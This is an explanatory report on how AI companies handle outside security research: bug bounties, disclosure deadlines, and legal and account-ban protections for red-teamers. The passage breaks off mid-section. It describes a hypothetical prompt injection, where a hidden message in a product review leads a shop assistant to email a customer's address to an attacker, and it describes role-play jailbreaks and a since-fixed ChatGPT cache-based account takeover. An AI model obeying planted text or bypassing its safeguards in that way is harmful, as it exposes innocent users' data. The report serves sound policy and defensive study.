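# AI companies and independent security researchers: bug bounties, disclosure and legal protection since ChatGPT

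## Reporting security flaws before and after chatbots

Software companies have long received reports of security problems from independent researchers, the people and firms that examine a product from outside. Some are students or hobbyists, some make a living from it, and some belong to firms that study other companies' products. They look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone break a system's security, for example by reading another user's data. Over about thirty years, researchers and vendors, the companies that make or run the products, have settled into customs for who may test what, how long the vendor has to fix a problem, whether anyone pays, and when the public finds out. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies that build AI systems have had to work out how far these customs suit products that go wrong in new ways.

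### Why outsiders look, and what vendors fear

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* starts from the premise that people other than a product's vendor can also find its flaws. The guide is the handbook of CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with each other.

The outsiders' motives vary. Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, collected the memories of people who built the trade. Pedram Amini started out by exploring his university's network and telling the staff what he found. Dino Dai Zovi broke into an Apple laptop for a contest in 2007 and said he did it for the credit. Money matters too. Charlie Miller prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser for the same contest in a later year, but the rules let him use only one. He saw no benefit to himself in telling Apple about the other, so he kept it for a year and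 won with it again. Anyone else who found that flaw in the meantime could have used it against Safari's users. Researchers do sometimes find the same bug independently. Amini, who helped start two programs that buy bugs, recalled three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same one at about the same time.

Vendors have some unflattering reasons to prefer silence about flaws, and some good ones. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press. A vendor may also fear the testing itself, since a careless tester can crash a live service or read customers' data. Once a description of a flaw is public, attackers can use it against customers who do not yet have the fix.

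### One bug from discovery to repair

An invented example shows how researchers normally report a security flaw. A researcher orders a print from an online photo shop and notices that the web address of her order page ends in the order number. She opens a second account, orders another print, then goes back to the first account and puts the second order's number in the web address. The second order's page appears, so any customer could read any other customer's name and postal address.

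Before testing, she had looked for the shop's vulnerability disclosure program, a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws. The program is a bug bounty because the shop pays for valid reports. Its rules include a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the shop accepts. They also include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who tests in good faith and follows the rules. Without that promise, people who probe systems uninvited can face legal action under US anti-hacking law.

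She sends in the steps. An employee of the shop, or of a platform that runs bounties for other companies, then triages the report, which means checking whether it is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. The employee repeats her steps and grades the flaw's severity; on Bugcrowd, one such platform, P1 is the most serious grade. A programmer finds that the server never checks who owns an order, and adds the check. The researcher tries again, gets an error page and collects her money. If the flaw had been in software that many shops install, it would normally also have a CVE, a public identifier for one specific vulnerability, which people worldwide use to track fixes.

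She still has to choose among three ways of handling publication. She can report the flaw privately and let the shop decide whether to tell the public. Most bug bounties still require this, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, a project that helps companies write disclosure rules. The danger is that a shop under no pressure does nothing, and its customers never learn of the risk. Or she can publish everything at once. Customers can then protect themselves and demand action, and other researchers can confirm the finding, but thieves can exploit it, and the shop has had no time to prepare.

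Coordinated disclosure is a middle course in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The drawback is that customers don't know about the flaw for weeks or months, while someone else may find it. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher must either extend it or publish and put customers at risk. Many people call this "responsible" disclosure, a term that CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects as too vague.

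### When vendors went to court

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could take over Cisco's routers, which direct traffic across the internet. ISS withdrew the talk under pressure from Cisco, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005), and the organizers let Cisco's employees tear its ten pages out of the conference proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him and Black Hat the same day for copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets, as eWeek reported in *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). A day later Lynn accepted a permanent injunction that required him to hand over his materials and name anyone he had given the information to. It barred him from giving the talk again but let him keep studying Cisco's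 products by lawful means.

Lynn argued in his defense that attackers might build a worm that spread from router to router, and that waiting a year would not serve the country. Cisco said in its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) that it objected to how the flaw was disclosed, not to its discovery. Cisco and ISS had prepared a substitute talk that covered the flaw without Cisco's code. Lynn's lawyer, Jennifer Granick, thought the settlement was reasonable and said of the two sides, "Cisco has a gazillion dollars and he is an unemployed guy." She worried more about Cisco's argument during the negotiations that its license forbids customers from taking the software apart to see how it works. If courts enforce such clauses, vendors can use their licenses to shut out researchers.

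Lynn had defied the vendor's timetable, but three academics who kept to the customary one also ended up under an injunction. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, the algorithm inside a device that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the Swiss chip maker in November 2012, nine months before they were to present their paper. The custom at the time was to give hardware makers about six months (Communications of the ACM, 2013). The chip maker reacted slowly. Volkswagen, which had put the device in millions of cars, heard of the paper in May 2013 and went to court in London. In June a judge ruled that the security of the cars outweighed academic free speech.

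The symposium published the paper two years late, and its organizers, King and Henderson (2015), expressed "delight" in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*. Only one sentence was missing, according to the security firm Bitdefender. The researchers also maintained that a program containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009, so it is doubtful that the delay kept much from car thieves. A Dutch court had ruled the other way in 2008, when the chip maker NXP tried to stop a paper on flaws in a transit-card chip. The judge held that freedom of expression covered the publication and that the researchers had acted with care. Whether good conduct protected a researcher depended a good deal on the country.

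### Bounties and the 90-day deadline

Other vendors paid for bug reports. In October 1995 the browser maker Netscape offered prizes to users who were first to report a bug in a test version of its software, according to the news report *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995). By Fisher's account, the idea caught on only in 2004, when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for a critical security bug. Lucas Adamski of Mozilla said that an underground market for bugs already existed and the company wanted to give finders another way to sell. In 2009 Miller, Dai Zovi and a third researcher held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs" at a conference. They complained that vendors' own staff earned salaries for the same work.

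Google started a bounty in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013, according to Briefly's *Bug bounties*. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, platforms that earn money by connecting researchers with client companies, both date from 2012. Early Bugcrowd figures in eWeek's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs* show that researchers sent in 37,227 reports over 30 months, of which 7,958, about one in five, held a valid vulnerability. Clients paid roughly $724,000 to 566 people, an average of about $1,279 each for the whole period. A bounty shows that a vendor welcomes reports, but Ellis and Stevens, who interviewed bounty hackers for *Bounty Everything*, describe the work as piecework without the job security or inside access of a company's own security staff.

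Researchers also set deadlines for publishing flaws, because some vendors accepted reports and then delayed the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team set up in 2014 to find flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gave every vendor 90 days before it published a flaw. Around that time some fixes took more than six months, but by 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported within the deadline, as Willis (2020) reported for Project Zero. From 2021 the team allowed another 30 days for users to install the fix. Ninety days became the usual deadline, though CERT/CC's default is 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys bugs, allows 120.

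That norm is now giving way because of AI. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She argued that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work backward from a fix to an attack almost at once. The schedule is gradual because vendors told the team that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws or lead some companies to give up on the deadline altogether. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut its window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days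 For Serious Bugs* (2026) pointed out that the change covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others. It does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### What changes with a chatbot

Suppose the photo shop now adds an AI assistant that can look up a customer's orders and send email. The assistant can fail in at least three ways.

- **Data leak.** A mistake in the shop's server loads one customer's chat history into another customer's window. The model has done nothing wrong. This is the order-page bug again, and a programmer can fix it the same way.
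- **Prompt injection.** This is text planted by an attacker that an AI system treats as instructions. Someone hides a message to the assistant inside a product review. Another customer asks for a summary of the reviews, and the assistant obeys the hidden message and emails that customer's address to the attacker.
- **Jailbreak.** This is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A customer wraps a forbidden request in a long piece of role-play, and the assistant plays along. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

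The leak is a flaw in the software around the model, and the jailbreak is a flaw in the model's behavior. Prompt injection involves both, because the model followed text in a review as an instruction and the software let it send email without anyone's approval. "Flaw" here means any condition that lets an AI system violate its security, safety or usage policy, which includes every vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two views of how much the distinction matters. One view is that AI flaws are special because attackers exploit rules that a model has learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that people wrote. The other is that only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever mechanism it exploits.

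The outcome view works well for deciding what is serious, but it helps less with triage and repair. Anyone who repeated the researcher's steps for the order-page bug saw the same page, whereas a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time because the software usually picks each word partly by chance. A trick may work in three attempts out of twenty and fail when the vendor's employee tries it twice. The employee also needs to know exactly what the researcher was using, which was easier to establish for the order page. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the model, its version, the product through which the person reached it and the person's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems it compares ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

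The order-page bug could also be fixed by correcting a line of code. A model's behavior comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted in training, and no programmer can identify the few that made it obey the review. The vendor can train the model further or put a filter in front of it, but these only make the failure rarer. It can also limit the damage with ordinary code, for example by requiring the customer to approve every email. The lack of a certain fix complicates coordinated disclosure, which depends on someone being able to say that a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich writes that even with conventional software, Project Zero often goes back and forth with a vendor several times before they agree that a flaw is fixed.

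Models from different companies can also share a weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a weakness that affects five chatbots has to send five reports in five formats.

The flaws also differ in whom they hurt. The leak and the injection both expose a customer who did nothing unusual, while the jailbreak happens in the user's own session and only the user who worked to get the output sees it. Vendors' rules follow this distinction fairly closely. In a study of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues put the share in scope at 91% for flaws defined by traditional security goals, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks can still hurt other people, though, since a user who extracts instructions for a weapon can use them to harm people who never used the chatbot.

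OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023 and other AI companies have published rules of their own, but 36% of the vendors in that study had no channel for reports. To treat researchers as partners, vendors would have to do more than open a channel. They would have to permit testing even when it consists of getting a model to produce forbidden output, accept reports about the model's behavior as well as its code, and pay for the work of pinning down a failure that occurs three times in twenty. They would also have to let researchers publish when a vendor cannot fix a flaw or does not agree that it is one. The question is how many of these terms AI companies now offer, and to which researchers.

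## Legal protection and account bans

The researcher who tested the photo shop had permission because the shop's rules allowed her to look for flaws. Testing a chatbot on its maker's servers requires an account, and opening one usually means accepting terms of service that forbid the test. A researcher who wants to learn whether a model will give instructions for making a weapon has to ask for them, which breaks the company's usage policy whatever she plans to do with the answer.

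### What the tester risks

The most likely consequence for a researcher who breaks an AI company's terms is that the company closes her account. If she studies AI for a living, she probably needs that account for her other work too. Breaking the terms also gives the company grounds to sue, and two US laws could add to her legal risk.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. A chatbot's maker could argue that it authorized a researcher to chat with the model but not to attack it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The maker could argue that the model's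 safeguards are such a measure and that a jailbreak gets around them. Some willful violations of Section 1201 for profit are crimes.

Researchers have reason to take the CFAA seriously. Ahn and Contarino (2022), in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, write that federal prosecutors in 2000 charged a person who had found a flaw in an email system and reported it to the provider. The prosecutors dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed. Plaintiffs have also cited the law in civil suits against security researchers.

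Fewer cases involving chatbots are on record. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by The New York Times, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, not threatening an independent researcher, but it was still willing to describe prompting as hacking.

### What federal prosecutors promised in 2022

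In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy in the prosecutors' manual, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

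The department also ruled out charges against people who only break the terms of a service that anyone can sign up for. One of its examples is using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits pseudonyms. Typing a jailbreak into one's own chatbot account looks much the same, so federal prosecution for that alone seems unlikely.

If a company expressly withdraws a user's access in an unambiguous written order that she receives and understands, the department considers her unauthorized from then on. It is unclear whether an automated ban notice would count, so a researcher who opens a new account after one takes a risk that she did not take with the jailbreak itself.

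The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and loosely, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, and states can still apply their own anti-hacking laws, some of them broader than the federal one, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). Ahn and Contarino add that the word "solely" leaves prosecutors free to prosecute research done with mixed motives, and that a later administration can withdraw the policy at will. They also think the policy may make civil suits more likely, because it draws attention to the department's view that such research technically violates the law.

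The phrase "security flaw" also fits some AI research poorly, because a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to Black users or encourages self-harm may find a serious problem that is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and was still waiting in January 2026.

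### Seven developers and their bans

With the law this uncertain, a lot depends on what each company allows. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers. "Red teaming" here means attacking a system to find its flaws. The paper's 23 authors included AI researchers and lawyers, and some had run into these obstacles themselves. The table shows the parts of the comparison that matter most to testers.

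| Developer and system | Legal promise to researchers | Explains why it blocked a request | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | In part | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research only; Anthropic alone judges good faith | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | In part | Yes |
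| Meta, Llama 2 | Security research only; Meta alone judges good faith | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Allows adversarial attacks if the tester reports the results, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |

OpenAI widened its promise after reading an early draft of the paper, which partly explains its entry. The authors still found the promise's scope ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted, and got no answer.

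"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts in the course of public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done. Two published cases are easier to assess.

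Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney closed those too and kept his subscription fees. Around the same time, it changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who try to violate others' intellectual property. The terms also included a warning to infringers that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

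The other case involved Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers studying jailbreaks found that repeated failed attempts on Ernie led to account suspension. They left it out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble, so the risk of suspension varies between companies.

Fear of a ban can shape research even when no ban follows. Longpre and coauthors reported, from conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that some researchers chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, and that some shared findings only with close contacts. Much of the work went into Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and attack on their own computers without risking suspension. Longpre and coauthors acknowledge that these were informal conversations with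 people who had gone ahead with safety research. The sample may understate the problem because it leaves out researchers whom the risk deterred altogether.

The risk is also uneven. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without connections to the big labs fear losing their accounts and perhaps the chance of a job at those companies. He and his coauthors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get into its researcher access program, and that an applicant who knew nobody might not hear back.

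### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

The paper proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. Under one of them, the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the work as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

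The proposal differs from the promises in the table in two ways. It would cover every kind of output that the usage policy forbids, so a test for hate speech would get the same protection as a test for a data leak. It would also prevent the company from being the only judge of good faith, which the proposal treats as the most important condition.

A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" therefore proposes a technical safe harbor, in which the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. The company would have to offer an appeal and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. It could not reject research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it.

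The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes two ways a company could protect good-faith researchers from account bans. The company could let universities and nonprofits vouch for their own researchers and hold those institutions responsible for misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register a project beforehand, giving their affiliation, account, timeline and the forbidden topics they meant to test. If the company's filters flagged an account with no registered project, staff could suspend it. If the project was registered, staff would check whether the flagged prompts matched the plan, and the researcher could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

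In return, the researcher would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, stay out of other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The registration scheme could exclude some of the people bug bounties were built around, because one of its criteria for sparing an account is affiliation with a recognized academic or research institution. A self-taught hacker who has found dozens of real flaws might not pass, though a student at a large university would. Companies also cannot waive criminal law. In some places, knowingly getting a model to produce certain images is a crime even in a test, and the paper called for governments to write rules for such testing.

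In March 2024, the researchers released an open letter asking for both commitments, through a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The brief, published in February 2025, found that companies' terms still did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. OpenAI's expanded promise, which came before the letter, is the clearest concession the campaign won.

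### Telling researchers from abusers

Companies have a reason to forbid these tests, because a person who wants weapon instructions types much the same words as a person checking whether the model will refuse. If researchers are exempt, abusers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from abusers without large costs to the company.

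They reply that the protection would depend on what people do, which can be checked afterward. An abuser is unlikely to report the flaw or to keep it quiet until the company has had time to respond. Anyone who broke those rules, or the law, would lose the protection, and the company could sue as before. The researcher would have to justify her actions in court. This reasoning comes from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media platforms. Its drafters argued that such a promise would enable no more abuse than already happens without it.

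Judging a researcher's conduct after the fact works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to review months of it. It works less well for account bans, because the model may have already written out harmful instructions by the time anyone reviews the account, and banning the user will not take them back. Registering researchers helps, but a patient abuser with a university address could register too.

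Bans may also fail to keep out malicious users. Southen, who was not hiding, got back onto Midjourney twice, and someone with worse intentions could presumably do the same. Strict enforcement may therefore mostly stop the people who obey it. The paper acknowledges that others may weigh the risks differently and says the trade-off deserves more empirical study. Companies have the best evidence, since they can see who gets banned and what those users were doing.

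### The Copyright Office's partial win

Researchers also asked the government for protection. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers which activities to exempt from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI, including the sharing of methods and findings, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, supported the idea. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full.

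The Register's reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more useful to researchers than the refusal suggests. Section 1201 protects only measures that control access by requiring a user to apply some key, process or treatment. The Register looked at three kinds of safeguard: filters on a model's inputs and outputs, hidden instructions added to each prompt, and extra training that makes a model refuse. None of them controls access, she reasoned, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through in normal use.

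She considered a jailbreak to be just another prompt, and saw no evidence that the system handles it differently from other prompts. In her view, a company that punishes a user for jailbreaking is enforcing its own reading of its terms. She took the same view of opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban, and of pacing requests to stay within a rate limit.

She also found no sign that section 1201 was holding researchers back. The team that ran into trouble with Baidu had never mentioned fear of the law. Southen had returned to Midjourney without any threat under section 1201. The safe harbor paper gave no example of research dropped because of the statute. She thought an exemption might even do harm by implying that everything outside it was illegal.

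Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy told AI red teamers that they had "cause to celebrate". Their enthusiasm calls for slight caution, since their post describes testimony by the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification. Still, the clarification has practical value. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office's reading of the law.

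Geiger and Chopra called the result mixed because the Register's reading of the law is not an exemption, and a judge could disagree with it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these rules, agreed with the Register about new accounts and request limits but argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions does get around an access control. Breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose probably remains illegal, according to Geiger and Chopra. The Register was interpreting only copyright law, so opening a new account, though safe under section 1201, may still create legal risk under the CFAA.

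For the next round, the office took petitions until August 24, 2026 and issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. Exemptions renewed in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a new one for AI research would probably not help anyone before late 2027. Even then, it would not restore a banned account. The Register pointed out that AI services may stay closed to researchers for practical reasons unrelated to the law.

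### What Europe's code asks

Europe has addressed lawsuits and bans together, though for a smaller group of people. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing to regulators, but the company's own staff can do the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

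Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against the evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account.

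The conditions resemble those in the safe harbor paper. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The main difference from the paper's proposal is that the promise covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, so an outsider who tests the public chatbot on her own initiative probably cannot rely on it.

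### HackerOne's template

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company running a program on its platform can adopt. It had offered a similar text for ordinary security research since 2022.

A company makes the promise when an administrator selects "Yes" on its program's settings page. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch the setting off. A badge on the company's public page lets researchers see the promise before they start.

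A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. It promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and it waives, "on a limited basis", any terms of service or usage rules that would get in the way. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will, at the researcher's request, make known that the research was done in good faith.

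The researcher must be looking for a potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome". The last term covers biased or harmful answers that may fall outside the Justice Department's definition. She has to avoid harming people, use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer, and report to the company while its program is running. She can lose the protection by refusing to hand over findings without payment, causing needless damage, taking sensitive data or copying the model to build a competing product. If she is unsure whether something is allowed, she should ask first.

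The text covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the photo shop adopted it, the researcher could test the shop's assistant without risk from the shop, but the firm that supplies the underlying model would not have promised her anything. Adopting the text also does not change a program's scope.

Account bans are the larger gap. The text includes no appeal and no duty to restore an account, although a company that has waived a rule would find it awkward to close an account for breaking it. The text provides the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

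HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but in Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 7, 2026, the entries for both the AI safe harbor and HackerOne's older one were blank. An earlier Anthropic program, now closed to new reports, included the older safe harbor but not the AI one.

Anthropic instead promises not to take legal action against anyone who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy. It generally presumes that people who follow the rules are acting in good faith. If the policy changes, earlier reports stay under the version that applied when they were made.

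HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance advises against letting a company decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under the guidance, if the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research, and the company should not withdraw protection afterward. Anthropic's policy still contained the sole-discretion wording two years after the 2024 paper criticized it. Anthropic's bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report to a separate email address.

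## Which flaws AI companies accept

A program's scope determines which reports a company accepts, even from researchers who have permission to test and follow the rules. Anthropic's bounty, for instance, excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI's first program focused on the kinds of flaws already found in ordinary software.

### Account takeovers in March 2023

In March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT opened to the public, OpenAI had no bug bounty. Gal Nagli, founder of the security firm Shockwave, was examining what happens when someone logs in to ChatGPT. The user's browser requests the account details from an address on OpenAI's site and receives a name, an email address and an access token, a string of characters that identifies the user to the server. Anyone who holds the token can use the account.

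OpenAI also ran a caching server, which keeps copies of files that are the same for every visitor, such as the style sheets that set a page's fonts and colors. Nagli wrote a link that led to the account details but ended in ".css", as a style sheet's address does. If a victim clicked it, the site returned the victim's details and the caching server stored them like any public file. The attacker could then open the same link and get the copy, including the token.

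OpenAI told the caching server to stop storing that address, and Nagli praised the quick response, according to Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*. But another researcher, Ayoub Fathi, got past the fix by adding a few characters to the link. He found that the same trick worked on the other addresses through which ChatGPT sends data, so an attacker could read the titles of a victim's chats and then the chats themselves. Arghire, in *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*, reported that Fathi worked with OpenAI until it had closed the remaining holes. Neither researcher received any money.

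Days before these reports, a separate bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI traced it to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. If a server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the requested data stayed in the connection and could go to the next user of that connection. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

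None of these bugs involved the model's behavior. They resemble the photo shop's order-page bug, and a company with an ordinary bug bounty would have known how to handle them all.

### What OpenAI's first bounty left out

SC Media reported that Nagli offered on Twitter to help catch such cases if OpenAI set up a paid program. OpenAI (2023) launched one on April 11, inviting security researchers, ethical hackers and "technology enthusiasts" to submit flaws through Bugcrowd. It rewarded 14 flaws on the first day, and the total had reached 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company raised its rewards in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

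The program covered OpenAI's software but not the behavior of its models. Issues with the content of prompts and answers were "strictly out of scope" unless the researcher could also show a security effect on a covered service that OpenAI could verify directly. TechTarget quoted OpenAI's reason at the launch, which was that safety problems in a model are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly and often take a lot of research to address. OpenAI asked people to report these problems on a feedback form so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

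OpenAI gave the same reason in a copy of its rules from November 2025, with a warning in capital letters before and after it telling readers to stop and not skim, presumably because people kept sending these reports. The rules exclude jailbreaks, getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do them, and getting it to write malicious code. They also exclude hallucinations, in which the model makes things up, such as by pretending to reveal secrets.

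One exclusion covers code that runs in ChatGPT's sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the code can do no damage. ChatGPT can also produce fake output without running any code. Either can lead a researcher to believe mistakenly that she has broken into OpenAI's machines. The rules ask anyone who believes this to run a command that names the operating system. If the output shows a particular version from 2016, she is still inside the sandbox and has found an intended feature.

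OpenAI's safe harbor still covers research that follows the policy and concerns model behavior. In "very limited cases" the company might reward academic work on model safety sent to a separate email address. OpenAI also distinguishes between software and models when it assigns CVE identifiers. Its assignment policy, published in November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content rules (OpenAI, 2025).

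### How 264 vendors write their rules

OpenAI's exclusions are close to the norm, judging by the University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors. Piao and colleagues took their list of companies from nine AI-related categories in the product catalog of Gartner, a market research firm, because many firms advertise AI but use little of it in their products. They looked for each company's way to report flaws in the standard file that many websites use to publish security contacts, on bounty platforms, and through web searches.

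Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of the sample, though about a quarter of those had a web page about security. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure program without payment, and 8% offered little more than an email address. Only 8% of companies that make models had no channel, compared with 68% of firms that sell data science platforms. They suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the gap less alarming.

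Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI in their rules. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by subject. To check the labels, two of them separately labeled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high (0.816, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then counted each time a company named a kind of AI flaw as accepted or excluded.

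The table shows some of the counts. "Broken security goals" groups flaws that vendors define by their result, such as reading another customer's data or acting without authorization. Model extraction means stealing a model or rebuilding it from its answers. Data poisoning means planting bad examples in a model's training data, and adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model give wrong results.

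| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken security goals | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on few companies. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaks and three accepted them, so if one more did, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the numbers. Vendors mostly accept flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' own trade secrets, and mostly exclude flaws that only involve the model producing output it should not.

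Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles.

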